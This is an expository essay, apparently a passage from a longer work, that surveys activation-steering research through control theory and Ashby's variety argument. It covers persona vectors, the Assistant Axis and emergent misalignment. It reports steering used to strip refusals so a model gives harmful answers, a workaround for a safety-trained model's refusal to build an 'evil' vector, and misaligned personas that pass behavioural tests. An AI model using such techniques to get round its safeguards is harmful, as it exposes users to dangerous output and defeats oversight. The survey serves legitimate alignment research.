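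Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that suitable inputs existed for both ends of the scale, so the form of the request was probably the obstacle. Whether a narrow input works seems to depend heavily on what it is connected to. Gemma3-4B, for example, was almost perfectly accurate when asked for an even or odd number, or for a string of a given length.

Larger models were also easier to control. Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, one request could reach more of the formality scale as model size increased. This suggests that a more capable model need not be harder to steer through a narrow channel, although 14 billion parameters is small by current standards.

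Getting a model to produce a given value at some point is easier than getting it to produce that value on request. The 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for a formality chosen at random. The smaller models often overshot even when they got feedback from the script on how far off they were.

*GenCtrl* gives a guarantee about a measured property of the text, which is closer to behaviour than a guarantee about activations would be. The guarantee holds only for the chosen requests, opening prompts and measuring tool, so a model that passes with one template may fail with another.

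### Layers as time steps

Control theory can also describe what happens inside a model if we treat each layer as one time step. The activations are then the state, and the layer's computation takes the place of A. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses this picture to explain a weakness of ordinary steering vectors.

They track the average gap e between the activations on two sets of prompts, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't. Near the desired activations, the gap roughly follows

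e(k+1) = A(k)e(k) − A(k)u(k) + w(k)

where k is the layer, u the push and w a disturbance that arises because individual prompts differ from the average. An ordinary steering vector is proportional to the gap, so the push weakens as the gap closes and never quite closes it.

For a one-dimensional gap, let A be 0.8 and w be 0.06 at every layer. Without steering, the gap settles at 0.3. A push of half the gap reduces it to 0.1, where the push and the disturbance balance. To hold the gap at zero, the controller would have to keep pushing by 0.075 even when it measured no gap.

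Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a PID controller, which is standard in industry. It adds a term that accumulates past gaps, so the push persists after the gap has closed. A second added term responds to the gap's rate of change and limits overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the accumulated term cancels every part of a steady disturbance that a push can counteract. Any part in directions the pushes can't affect remains.

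This guarantee covers an average activation gap in a linear approximation. It doesn't cover any single prompt or apply directly to the text. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) point out in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that the method calculates its pushes in advance, so it is effectively open-loop in use. Every prompt gets the same pushes, so by the count in premise 2 the controller still has zero bits of variety.

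The controller that Skifstad and colleagues propose measures the activations while the model runs. At each layer it reads one number, the strength of a chosen feature, and compares it with a target:

push = (target − measured strength) × a fixed vector for that layer

The fixed vectors come from the linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared pushes. It accounts for how each push will propagate through later layers and avoids pushing harder than the task needs.

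The method needs a matrix A for every layer, and computing new ones for each prompt would be slow. Skifstad and colleagues found that they could reuse the matrices because a layer responds to small changes in much the same way on different prompts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the matrices for unrelated prompts in Gemma-2-2B scored up to about 0.8 in early and late layers. In the middle layers, the scores were around 0.5 even for prompts on the same subject.

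*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) found similar local linearity in models that control robots. A change in camera angle mainly affected a small subspace of the activations, the kind of structure that lets a controller with few inputs succeed.

Skifstad and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the feature can stray from its target. The limit adds the initial error to the approximation errors that build up from layer to layer, and it shrinks if the controlled system damps errors faster than new ones appear. The proof assumes that the layers are smooth and that the approximation error has a known bound. They estimated that bound from samples, and the resulting limit held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B.

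They also compared the methods on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The figures are the percentages of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic:

| Model | No steering | PID calculated in advance | PID with live measurement | Linear quadratic regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

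Live measurement made a large difference on Qwen and almost none on the other two. The two PID versions also define their targets differently, so measurement may not explain the whole gap on Qwen. The linear quadratic regulator did best on all three, although it measured only one number per layer.

### Choosing when to steer

A controller can also keep the direction and strength of its steering fixed and vary the timing. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) let a program steer only a set fraction of the tokens in a response, so at each token it makes a one-bit decision about whether to steer. One of their methods steers the tokens whose activations point least towards the target behaviour. A second, called CLABS, also keeps a running average of how far recent tokens fell short of the target, so a response that has fallen short for several tokens gets more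 steering than one that has done so only briefly.

In a test of toxicity reduction on Gemma 2 2B, every version steered about half the tokens with the same vector at the same strength. Choosing the tokens at random lowered the average toxicity score by 0.12, while CLABS lowered it by 0.24. The random version makes just as many one-bit decisions, but they carry no information about the text. Similarly, in Ashby's entropy formula, only moves that respond to the disturbance can lower the floor on outcome entropy.

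Steering about half the tokens to make text sound fearful or sad also produced 89–92% of the effect of steering all of them. These results come from two fairly small models, and automatic classifiers did the scoring.

Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS is stable if its settings stay within certain limits, and that its running average reduces the remaining error without removing it. They treat alignment with the target, measured along one direction in the activations, as a quantity that responds linearly to steering, and they assume it would settle without steering. By the data-rate theorem, such a system needs no information to stay stable, so the feedback only holds it closer to the target. They make no worst-case claim about real text generation.

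### When the feature moves and the behaviour doesn't

The guarantees for the steering methods all concern numbers inside the model, so their practical value depends on how closely those numbers correspond to what people care about. Even measurements of the finished text can differ. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama3-8B away from toxicity, 0.72% of the continuations were toxic according to a classifier and 4.36% according to a language model used as a judge. Both measures showed a large improvement over the unsteered model.

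Skifstad and colleagues found a wider gap when they used their controller to suppress refusals, as an attacker with access to a model's internals might. Gemma-2-9B refused all 104 harmful requests in the test without steering. When steered at the last token, it gave no stock refusals, but a classifier counted only 15 of its answers as harmful. In most of the others, the model neither refused nor provided what was requested.

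Applying the same control at every token position raised the number of harmful answers to 80. Skifstad and colleagues suspect that the model represents "not refusing" and "complying" as related but separate concepts, at least at the last token. If so, a controller could hold "not refusing" exactly on target without making the model comply.

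## Small settings that select behaviour a model already has

Premise 2 compares the few actions open to a controller with the vast number of things a model can write. This matters only if the variety in a good response has to pass through the controller. A customer at a jukebox with 1,024 songs makes a ten-bit choice, because 2^10 is 1,024. The three-minute recording that follows contains about 250 million bits at CD quality, none of which the customer supplied.

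Selecting an existing song takes far less information than specifying a new one. Suppose a model has 1,024 possible behaviours, each of which determines its response to every possible prompt. Ten bits are enough to select one, whether the behaviours are as simple as always answering "no" or as complex as those of a good doctor.

In an exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. The answer is about 49,800 bits if an artist chooses among ten intensities for each of 15,000 dots, but 1.58 bits if the Queen picks one of three finished designs. Ashby leaves the reader to explain the difference, but he notes a few lines earlier that the measure applies "not to the thing that results, but to the act of communication". The Queen needs so few bits because the artists have already made all the other choices.

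### Ashby on amplification

In the book's last chapter, "Amplifying Regulation", Ashby considers how a small regulator can bring a larger one into existence. In one example, changes in the mains voltage disturb an apparatus hundreds of times a second, far too often for its owner to correct by hand. A manufacturer's catalogue offers a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. Picking the stabiliser from these three takes 1.58 bits, and it then makes all the corrections.

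In another example, a water bath needs warming or cooling 100 times a day, or 36,500 one-bit corrections a year. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat supplies about 36 times that much in a year. It reads the water's temperature directly, so that information never has to pass through the owner.

Ashby compares this with a crane, whose driver moves a lever while coal or oil supplies the power to lift the load. Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator cannot magnify its own capacity, just as the driver cannot magnify his own strength under the conservation of energy. But both laws allow "supplementation" from another source. A regulator can therefore select or build a second one with more capacity than its own, as genes do when they produce a brain that learns from its surroundings.

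This seems to clash with Ashby's remark, three chapters earlier, that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "1 man-power". A dictator appoints ministers, who appoint officials, and together they can regulate far more than one person could. The two passages are consistent if "control" in the earlier one means only the variety the dictator personally supplies, but they contradict each other if it means all the regulation that follows from his choices.

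The remark still has some force, because officials, unlike thermostats, have aims of their own, and a dictator, who has only one person's attention, can check and correct very little of what they do.

A developer who adds a steering vector to a language model is in much the same position as the owner who buys a stabiliser. The vector has zero bits of variety while the model is running, as premise 2 states. But the model receives each prompt directly, as the thermostat senses the water's temperature, and can respond to each one differently. Premise 2 is right about the controller's variety but omits what the model can contribute to its own regulation. The size of that contribution depends on whether the model contains a behaviour worth selecting and whether a small setting can select it.

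### Traits and characters

In 2025 Anthropic introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy (flattering the user). Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to make them for 53 traits in two models. They computed each vector in the usual way, from prompts telling the model to show the trait and prompts telling it to avoid the trait. They then added the vector at strengths up to 2.5, and a language model scored the responses from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait.

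| Model | Traits already strong without steering | Traits that steering amplified | Traits with no usable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

A single direction could change a model's manner across many questions, but only for some traits. The settings also don't combine freely. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, some pairs of amplified traits weakened each other so much that neither came through properly. The 19 traits therefore offer fewer usable combinations than the 2^19, or 19 bits of choice, they would offer if each could be on or off independently.

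*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied whole characters instead of traits. The researchers had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was close to the consultant end. The researchers subtracted the average role-playing activation from the average assistant activation and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

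Moving the activations along this axis changes which character the model plays. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen. When it was steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced how often the models gave harmful answers when told to play a harmful character. Such prompts drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time without steering. The steered models usually still answered, but harmlessly. Llama 3.3 70B, cast as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, suggested vandalism without steering and boycotts with it. The vector contains nothing about boycotts, so the idea must have come from the model.

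Lu and colleagues also added the axis to base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. When given the opening "My job is to", the steered models more often described supportive work such as therapy or consulting. The assistant character seems to build on helpful human characters that the models had already learned from ordinary text.

A variant of the method, activation capping, steers only when the model strays too far from the assistant:

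h ← h − v × min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h,v⟩ is the strength of the activations h along it, and τ is the minimum strength allowed. If τ is 5, a strength of 2 rises to 5 and a strength of 7 does not change. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. That is a large effect for one direction per layer, but if 80% of attacks had succeeded before, about 32% would still succeed.

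### A character nobody meant to select

Training can also select a character by accident. In emergent misalignment, narrow training in bad conduct makes a model behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they asked the trained model for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on wrong advice about health, law and several other subjects had similar effects.

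To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features, to extract 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misconduct most. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most to passages in which morally dubious characters speak. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models.

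Picking one feature out of 2.1 million takes 21 bits, and choosing whether to add or subtract it takes one more. But finding the right feature took several deliberately misaligned models, a set of test questions and a thousand steering trials. Like the list of ten harmful outputs, this setting is short but took a lot of work to find.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because such a character is more likely to give it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account because it identified the relevant directions before any misaligned training. The change is also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misconduct of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1% of test answers, and a similar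 amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

### Thirteen numbers and a mathematics test

The smallest settings come from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W in a model as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and capture its most important directions, while the matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many weight matrices can share. Each number can therefore scale a fixed change in many parts of the model at once.

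With 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes or 208 bits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76% to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. With 120 numbers it reached 95%. On a wider set of six mathematics tests, most of them harder, it did as follows:

| Numbers trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Thirteen numbers thus produced about two-thirds of the improvement that came from training the whole model.

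A course in mathematics would not fit into 208 bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge and that training had to change only its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Their figures fit this explanation. Before this training, the model scored 76% on the school problems in one set-up and 88.2% in another, so the score seems to depend a good deal on how the questions are posed and the answers are read.

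In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of models whose reasoning had improved through trained steering vectors. The last-layer vector mainly affected the first word of the response, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Opening with "Step" commits the model to working through the problem, and the model then generates the steps itself.

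The kind of training also mattered. When Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers on worked solutions instead of rewards for right answers, the score reached only 83%. They argue that a worked solution contains many irrelevant details, which training has to store along with the relevant ones. A reward carries at most one bit of information, all of it about whether the answer was right. The training run that used rewards needed up to 90,000 of them to set the 208 bits in the 13 numbers.

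In the TinyLoRA experiments, larger Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5% of what full training achieved. Like the formality tests, this counts against the idea that a more capable model needs a wider channel. But the experiments covered only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance. Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems, which would have left less for the new training to add.

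Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn the difference between selecting and specifying into a formula. Let C(T) be the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task T, and C(T|θ) the length when the program can use a model θ. Then

I(T;θ) = C(T) − C(T|θ)

is the information that the model contains about the task. Whoever adapts the model has to supply only C(T|θ).

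Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit on its length. For models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the three tasks tested (mathematics, translation and following instructions). Models with only their original training often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores. After further training, much shorter programs reached the same scores. The number of bits needed to select a behaviour therefore depends on earlier training as well as on the task.

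### What the setting leaves open

A setting does nothing useful if the model lacks the behaviour. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector that makes a reasoning model backtrack, which means to stop and reconsider an earlier step. The researchers computed a working vector from the activations of the base model, which had not yet been trained in reasoning. But adding that vector to the base model produced no backtracking.

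Small settings also give only coarse control. Suppose a developer wants to choose, for each of 1,000 kinds of request, whether a model answers or refuses. There are 2^1,000 possible policies, and a ten-bit setting can reach only 1,024 of them. If the model gives a dangerous answer to some question under all 1,024, the developer needs a filter or more training to prevent it.

The Assistant Axis is coarse. Prompting a model to play an angel or a demon moved it about equally far from the assistant, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon. In ordinary chats, all the directions that distinguish characters together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think much of the rest reflects the content and grammar of the response.

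Repeated choices add variety here too, as they did with steering strengths, so a controller that makes them is more than a single small setting. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a base model writes the text while a classifier taken from a reasoning model decides which of several steering vectors to apply, and when. Each vector triggers one kind of reasoning step.

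A character selected once may not last. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from the assistant character in conversations about users' emotional troubles or the nature of AI, but stayed close to it while helping with code. But *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in much longer coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. A single reminder of the intended character largely restored the assistant's way of speaking.

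Anyone who wants harmful behaviour can select it with an equally small setting, since adding the toxic persona feature differs from subtracting it by only one bit. Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist who hadn't seen their steering results to judge which of 17 traits were desirable in a clinician. Six of the seven desirable traits were already strong in both models, but none of the ten undesirable ones was. Steering therefore had the most room to strengthen undesirable traits, such as reassuring a patient too early or becoming too intimate.

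A model's refusals don't reliably prevent it from being steered. The safety-trained gpt-oss-20b wouldn't write the examples needed to compute an "evil" vector. A vector from a retrained version of the model still brought out the trait in the original, although some refusals remained in its chain of thought.

Choosing from Ashby's catalogue also depends on accurate labels. If the box marked "mains stabiliser" contains a frequency changer, the buyer can't correct the error by choosing among three items. Researchers name a steering direction after the examples that activate it or the prompts that produced it, and the name may not describe everything the direction does. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering had different effects on what models said and how they played, so a model steered towards altruism may sound more generous than its moves are.

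Testing the model's behaviour doesn't always expose the problem. When as little as 5% of GPT-4o's additional training data was bad, the toxic persona feature became markedly more active, yet the model still scored zero for misalignment on Wang and colleagues' 44-question test. A developer can select one of 1,024 behaviours with ten bits, but needs at least 1,000 tests to check how the model handles 1,000 unrelated kinds of request.

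## What experiments show about activation steering

In many experiments, steering vectors change a model's behaviour less than a written instruction does, or they make its answers worse. These results don't necessarily support the argument from variety that a narrow channel can't govern a capable model, because steering can also fail when the vector points in the wrong direction, affects other behaviour too, or is applied too strongly. A better vector or a weaker push could fix those failures without widening the channel.

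### How to make a steering vector and apply it

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, sets out a common recipe, contrastive activation addition. For a sycophancy vector, it starts from 900 questions, each with a sycophantic answer and an opposite one. A program runs the model on both versions and records the activations at the answer, h⁺ for the first and h⁻ for the second. The vector for a given layer is the average difference over the N pairs:

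v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Suppose activations consist of two numbers. One pair gives (5, 2) and (2, 3), a difference of (3, −1), and another gives (4, 6) and (1, 4), a difference of (3, 2). The average difference is (3, 0.5). The first number differs by +3 in both pairs, so it probably has to do with sycophancy. The second differs in opposite directions, and averaging over more pairs would cancel such incidental differences more completely.

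To choose where to add the vector, Raj tried every layer at strengths of +1 and −1, then tested the nine layers around the best one at strengths from −2 to 2. The best layers were about a third to half of the way through three of the four models, and about two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5. The program added the vector from the start of the answer onward, though other methods also steer the prompt's tokens.

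A strength of 2 means little by itself, because activations are much larger in some layers and models than in others. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activations' usual length. If the usual length is 100, adding a vector of length 20 gives a fraction of 0.2.

The other common source of vectors is a sparse autoencoder, which learns to copy a model's activations by way of a much longer list of features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which only about ten are active at a time. An encoder converts the activations x into feature strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds x by adding up one direction d for each active feature, plus a constant b:

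x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Training rewards accurate copies and penalises every active feature, which tends to produce features that each correspond to something recognisable. To steer with feature f, a program can add its direction like any other vector or clamp the feature's strength at a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp it, and they add back whatever the autoencoder failed to copy, so the new activations are

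x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f

The contrastive method starts with a concept that researchers have chosen, while an autoencoder finds features that they have to label afterwards. They usually use a language model to write the labels, which are often poor.

### Vectors against instructions

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen ways to make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. They used 500 concepts and two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they steered the answers to ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it.

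A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. An answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

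| Method | What it changes | Steering score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction before the request | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | Trains small changes to the model's weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds one vector, found by training | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | Adds one vector, the average difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds one feature's direction | 0.165 | 0.695 |

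The winning instruction was also a narrow controller. The program put the same text before every request, so the instruction had zero bits of variety by the count in premise 2, just like the vectors. It was probably shorter than the vectors, too. Fifty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 take about 830 bits to write down, while a vector of 2,000 16-bit numbers takes 32,000. A shortage of variety therefore can't explain why vectors did worse than instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen point to the simpler fact that developers train these models to follow instructions.

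The two middle rows of vectors, ReFT-r1 and the difference of means, make a cleaner comparison because both methods add a single vector at the same layer, with the same choice of strengths. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high, so the gap must come from the vector itself. ReFT-r1 trains its vector to make the desired answers more likely, whereas the difference of means only describes how two sets of activations differ on average. The two vectors detect concepts equally well, so a vector that detects a concept well may still steer the model poorly.

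Later work improved the autoencoders' result without widening the channel. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that affect the output, and finds that few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They matched features to tags such as "baseball" and kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original test, but not as well as prompting. The simpler labels also helped prompting, so part of the gain may come from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen still regard feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it is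 more useful for research than for products.

Training narrows the gap further. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained adapter that only shifts activations scored 0.867 on the same 500 concepts with the smaller Gemma model, against 0.914 for LoRA. (LoRA's own score is much higher than in the original test, so only the comparison within the paper is safe.)

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison so far, and its results are less favorable to steering. It tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on language, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. Some newer methods beat prompting on the original score, but no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage overall.

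Their results include one sign that a wider channel helps. A method called PSR adjusts how strongly it steers at each token according to the activations. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the version that acts on all layers raised the concept rating by 1.31 points, while the single-layer version raised it by 0.78. The all-layer version also reduced fluency less, by 0.07 points compared with 0.38. This fits the argument from variety, because the all-layer version takes more measurements and has more possible actions. But it also spreads the steering over many layers, which might disrupt the model less even if the strengths never varied.

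### Why some concepts are easier to steer

Steering results differ widely between concepts, which average scores don't show. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), earlier researchers found that some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector produced the opposite of the intended effect. These differences suggest that variety is not the main obstacle, because the controller has the same number of settings for every concept.

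Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the examples from which researchers compute the vectors. They used 38 datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They defined steerability as a slope: how much the model's preference for the desired answer rises for each unit of strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

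SNR = ‖μ‖² / (spread of the positive examples + spread of the negative examples)

where μ is the average difference and the spreads are total variances. If the two groups' averages are 4 units apart and each group has a variance of 2, the ratio is 16/4, or 4. If each has a variance of 16, the groups overlap heavily and the ratio is 0.5.

Across all the models and datasets, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, which accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability. To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a concept. In these activations, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the computed vector matched the true direction. It was only weakly related to the number of other features present and unrelated to how much their directions overlapped.

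This suggests that many steering failures come from vectors that point in the wrong direction. The evidence is indirect, because the artificial activations contained one true direction by design. A real concept might have several directions, or none that works on every prompt, which could also lower the ratio. No single vector would then be right, and a controller might need to choose among several.

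More examples may not help much either. Yang and colleagues found that the difference of means reaches a relatively large part of its full effect with only a few examples. The average apparently converges quickly to a direction that isn't the best one for steering.

### What stronger steering costs

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affects a model's other abilities. They used Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that picks autoencoder features to match a plain-language request. They asked two Llama models 171 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects while trying to make the answers fit one of 14 styles, such as humorous, empathetic or concise. A language model rated the style from 0 to 5 and the coherence from 1 to 5.

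| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

The smaller model did worst when Auto Steer was used to give it an educational style. It answered only 25% of the questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would achieve. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance, but prompting hardly changed the larger model's style at all. They also call the trade-off fundamental, but testing one tool at the strengths it selects doesn't establish that. Weaker steering might have kept some of the change in style with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

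Raj varied the steering strength to find out how much a model can tolerate. Raj steered each of seven behaviours both up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, making 56 cases. In each case, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering the score on any of three general tests by more than a set amount, then checked that strength on new questions.

| Permitted loss | Cases with any usable strength | Cases that held up on new questions |
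|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Most of these cases therefore allow some useful steering with a modest loss. The weak results at 1 point may partly reflect statistical caution, because a strength failed if the data could not rule out a larger loss. The vectors had moderate effects, shifting the probability of the intended answer by about 12 percentage points on average. Random vectors had almost no effect, even when they were the same length or disrupted the model's other output just as much.

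Steering that stayed within the 3-point budget on three tests still lowered accuracy on school mathematics by about 10 points on average, although with only 64 questions, most of the individual drops could be due to chance. Multiple-choice results didn't always carry over to free text. There, steering sycophancy up or down worked as intended, but steering hallucination (making things up) in either direction slightly increased it.

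*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to prefer gentle steering. Under its assumptions, the benefit grows in proportion to the steering vector's length, while the harm to helpfulness grows with the square of that length. Suppose a vector of length s brings a benefit of 10s and a harm of 2s². At length 1, the benefit is 10 and the harm is 2, but at length 5 both are 50. The best length is 2.5, and any length above 5 does more harm than good.

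*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a geometric account of the damage. A model learns during training to handle activations in a certain region, and strong steering pushes them outside it. Later layers then receive activations unlike any in training. Excessive steering strength explains this kind of damage without reference to variety.

The benefit doesn't grow steadily for ever, though. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's behaviour as a matter of odds. In their account, examples in the prompt act as evidence for or against a pattern of behaviour, such as a narcissistic persona. Steering changes the starting odds, and on a logarithmic scale the two effects add:

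log odds = starting log odds + evidence from the prompt + effect of steering

If the log odds are −4, the behaviour has a probability of 1.8%. Adding 2 to the log odds three times raises that to 12%, 50% and then 88%, so equal steps change the probability by very unequal amounts. On Llama-3.1-8B, this formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths the researchers had held out.

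Here a fixed vector's lack of variety does cause a problem. If one prompt has log odds of −6 and another has log odds of −2, a push of 4 brings the second to a probability of 88% but the first to only 12%. A push of 8 brings both to at least 88%, but the second prompt gets twice the push it needs and, if harm grows with the square of strength, four times the harm. A controller that measured the activations and chose between two strengths could avoid this excess. This is a good reason to use the feedback methods described earlier, though the choice requires only one extra bit per prompt rather than thousands.

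### Features that move together

Steering one behaviour often changes others, because the directions for different concepts overlap in the activations. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that a sycophancy vector raised the success rate of attacks on a model's safeguards by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Removing a shared harmful component from the vector cut that increase to 4.7 points and preserved the effect on sycophancy. The corrected vector is just as fixed as the original, so more than half of the increase came from the harmful component rather than from the use of a fixed vector.

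Two other repairs support the same conclusion. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes a way to choose the vector that disturbs other activations least for a given amount of steering. Accuracy was up to 20% better than with ordinary vector addition at the same rate of behavioural success. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) traces the damage from one family of steering methods to attention. The vector changes which earlier tokens the model draws on, and a correction that limits this change improves the trade-off.

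Steering with prompts also has side effects. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite texts to change some of four measurable properties: reading difficulty, formality, length and range of vocabulary. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B to make a text harder to read, it usually made the text more formal too. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but still had large side effects.

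A written request can carry far more variety than a steering vector, and these requests could specify the direction and rough size of the change for each property, so the narrowness of the channel can't explain the side effects. The models could also do better. Generating many versions and keeping the closest one reduced the error, though it took a lot of computing, and further training brought a similar improvement on a simpler version of the task. Neither method removed the side effects entirely.

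### Models that return to the subject

If more capable models could counteract steering, a fixed vector would become less useful as models improved. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found a similar kind of resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an unrelated feature. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probabilities while a feature for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly correct explanation while the steering was still on.

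Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers. The new attempt was better in 3.8% of all its steered answers, compared with less than 1% for each of the other four models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters. None of the five models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. With an added instruction to stop if it went off topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of its answers, and the new attempt was better in 14.8% of its answers.

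Much of this self-correction is a response to the text rather than to the steering vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. Steering made correction harder, since the steered model tried in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time. But recent on-topic words alone could not explain how well the text stayed on topic after a restart, and switching off 26 related features made successful recoveries about a quarter less common.

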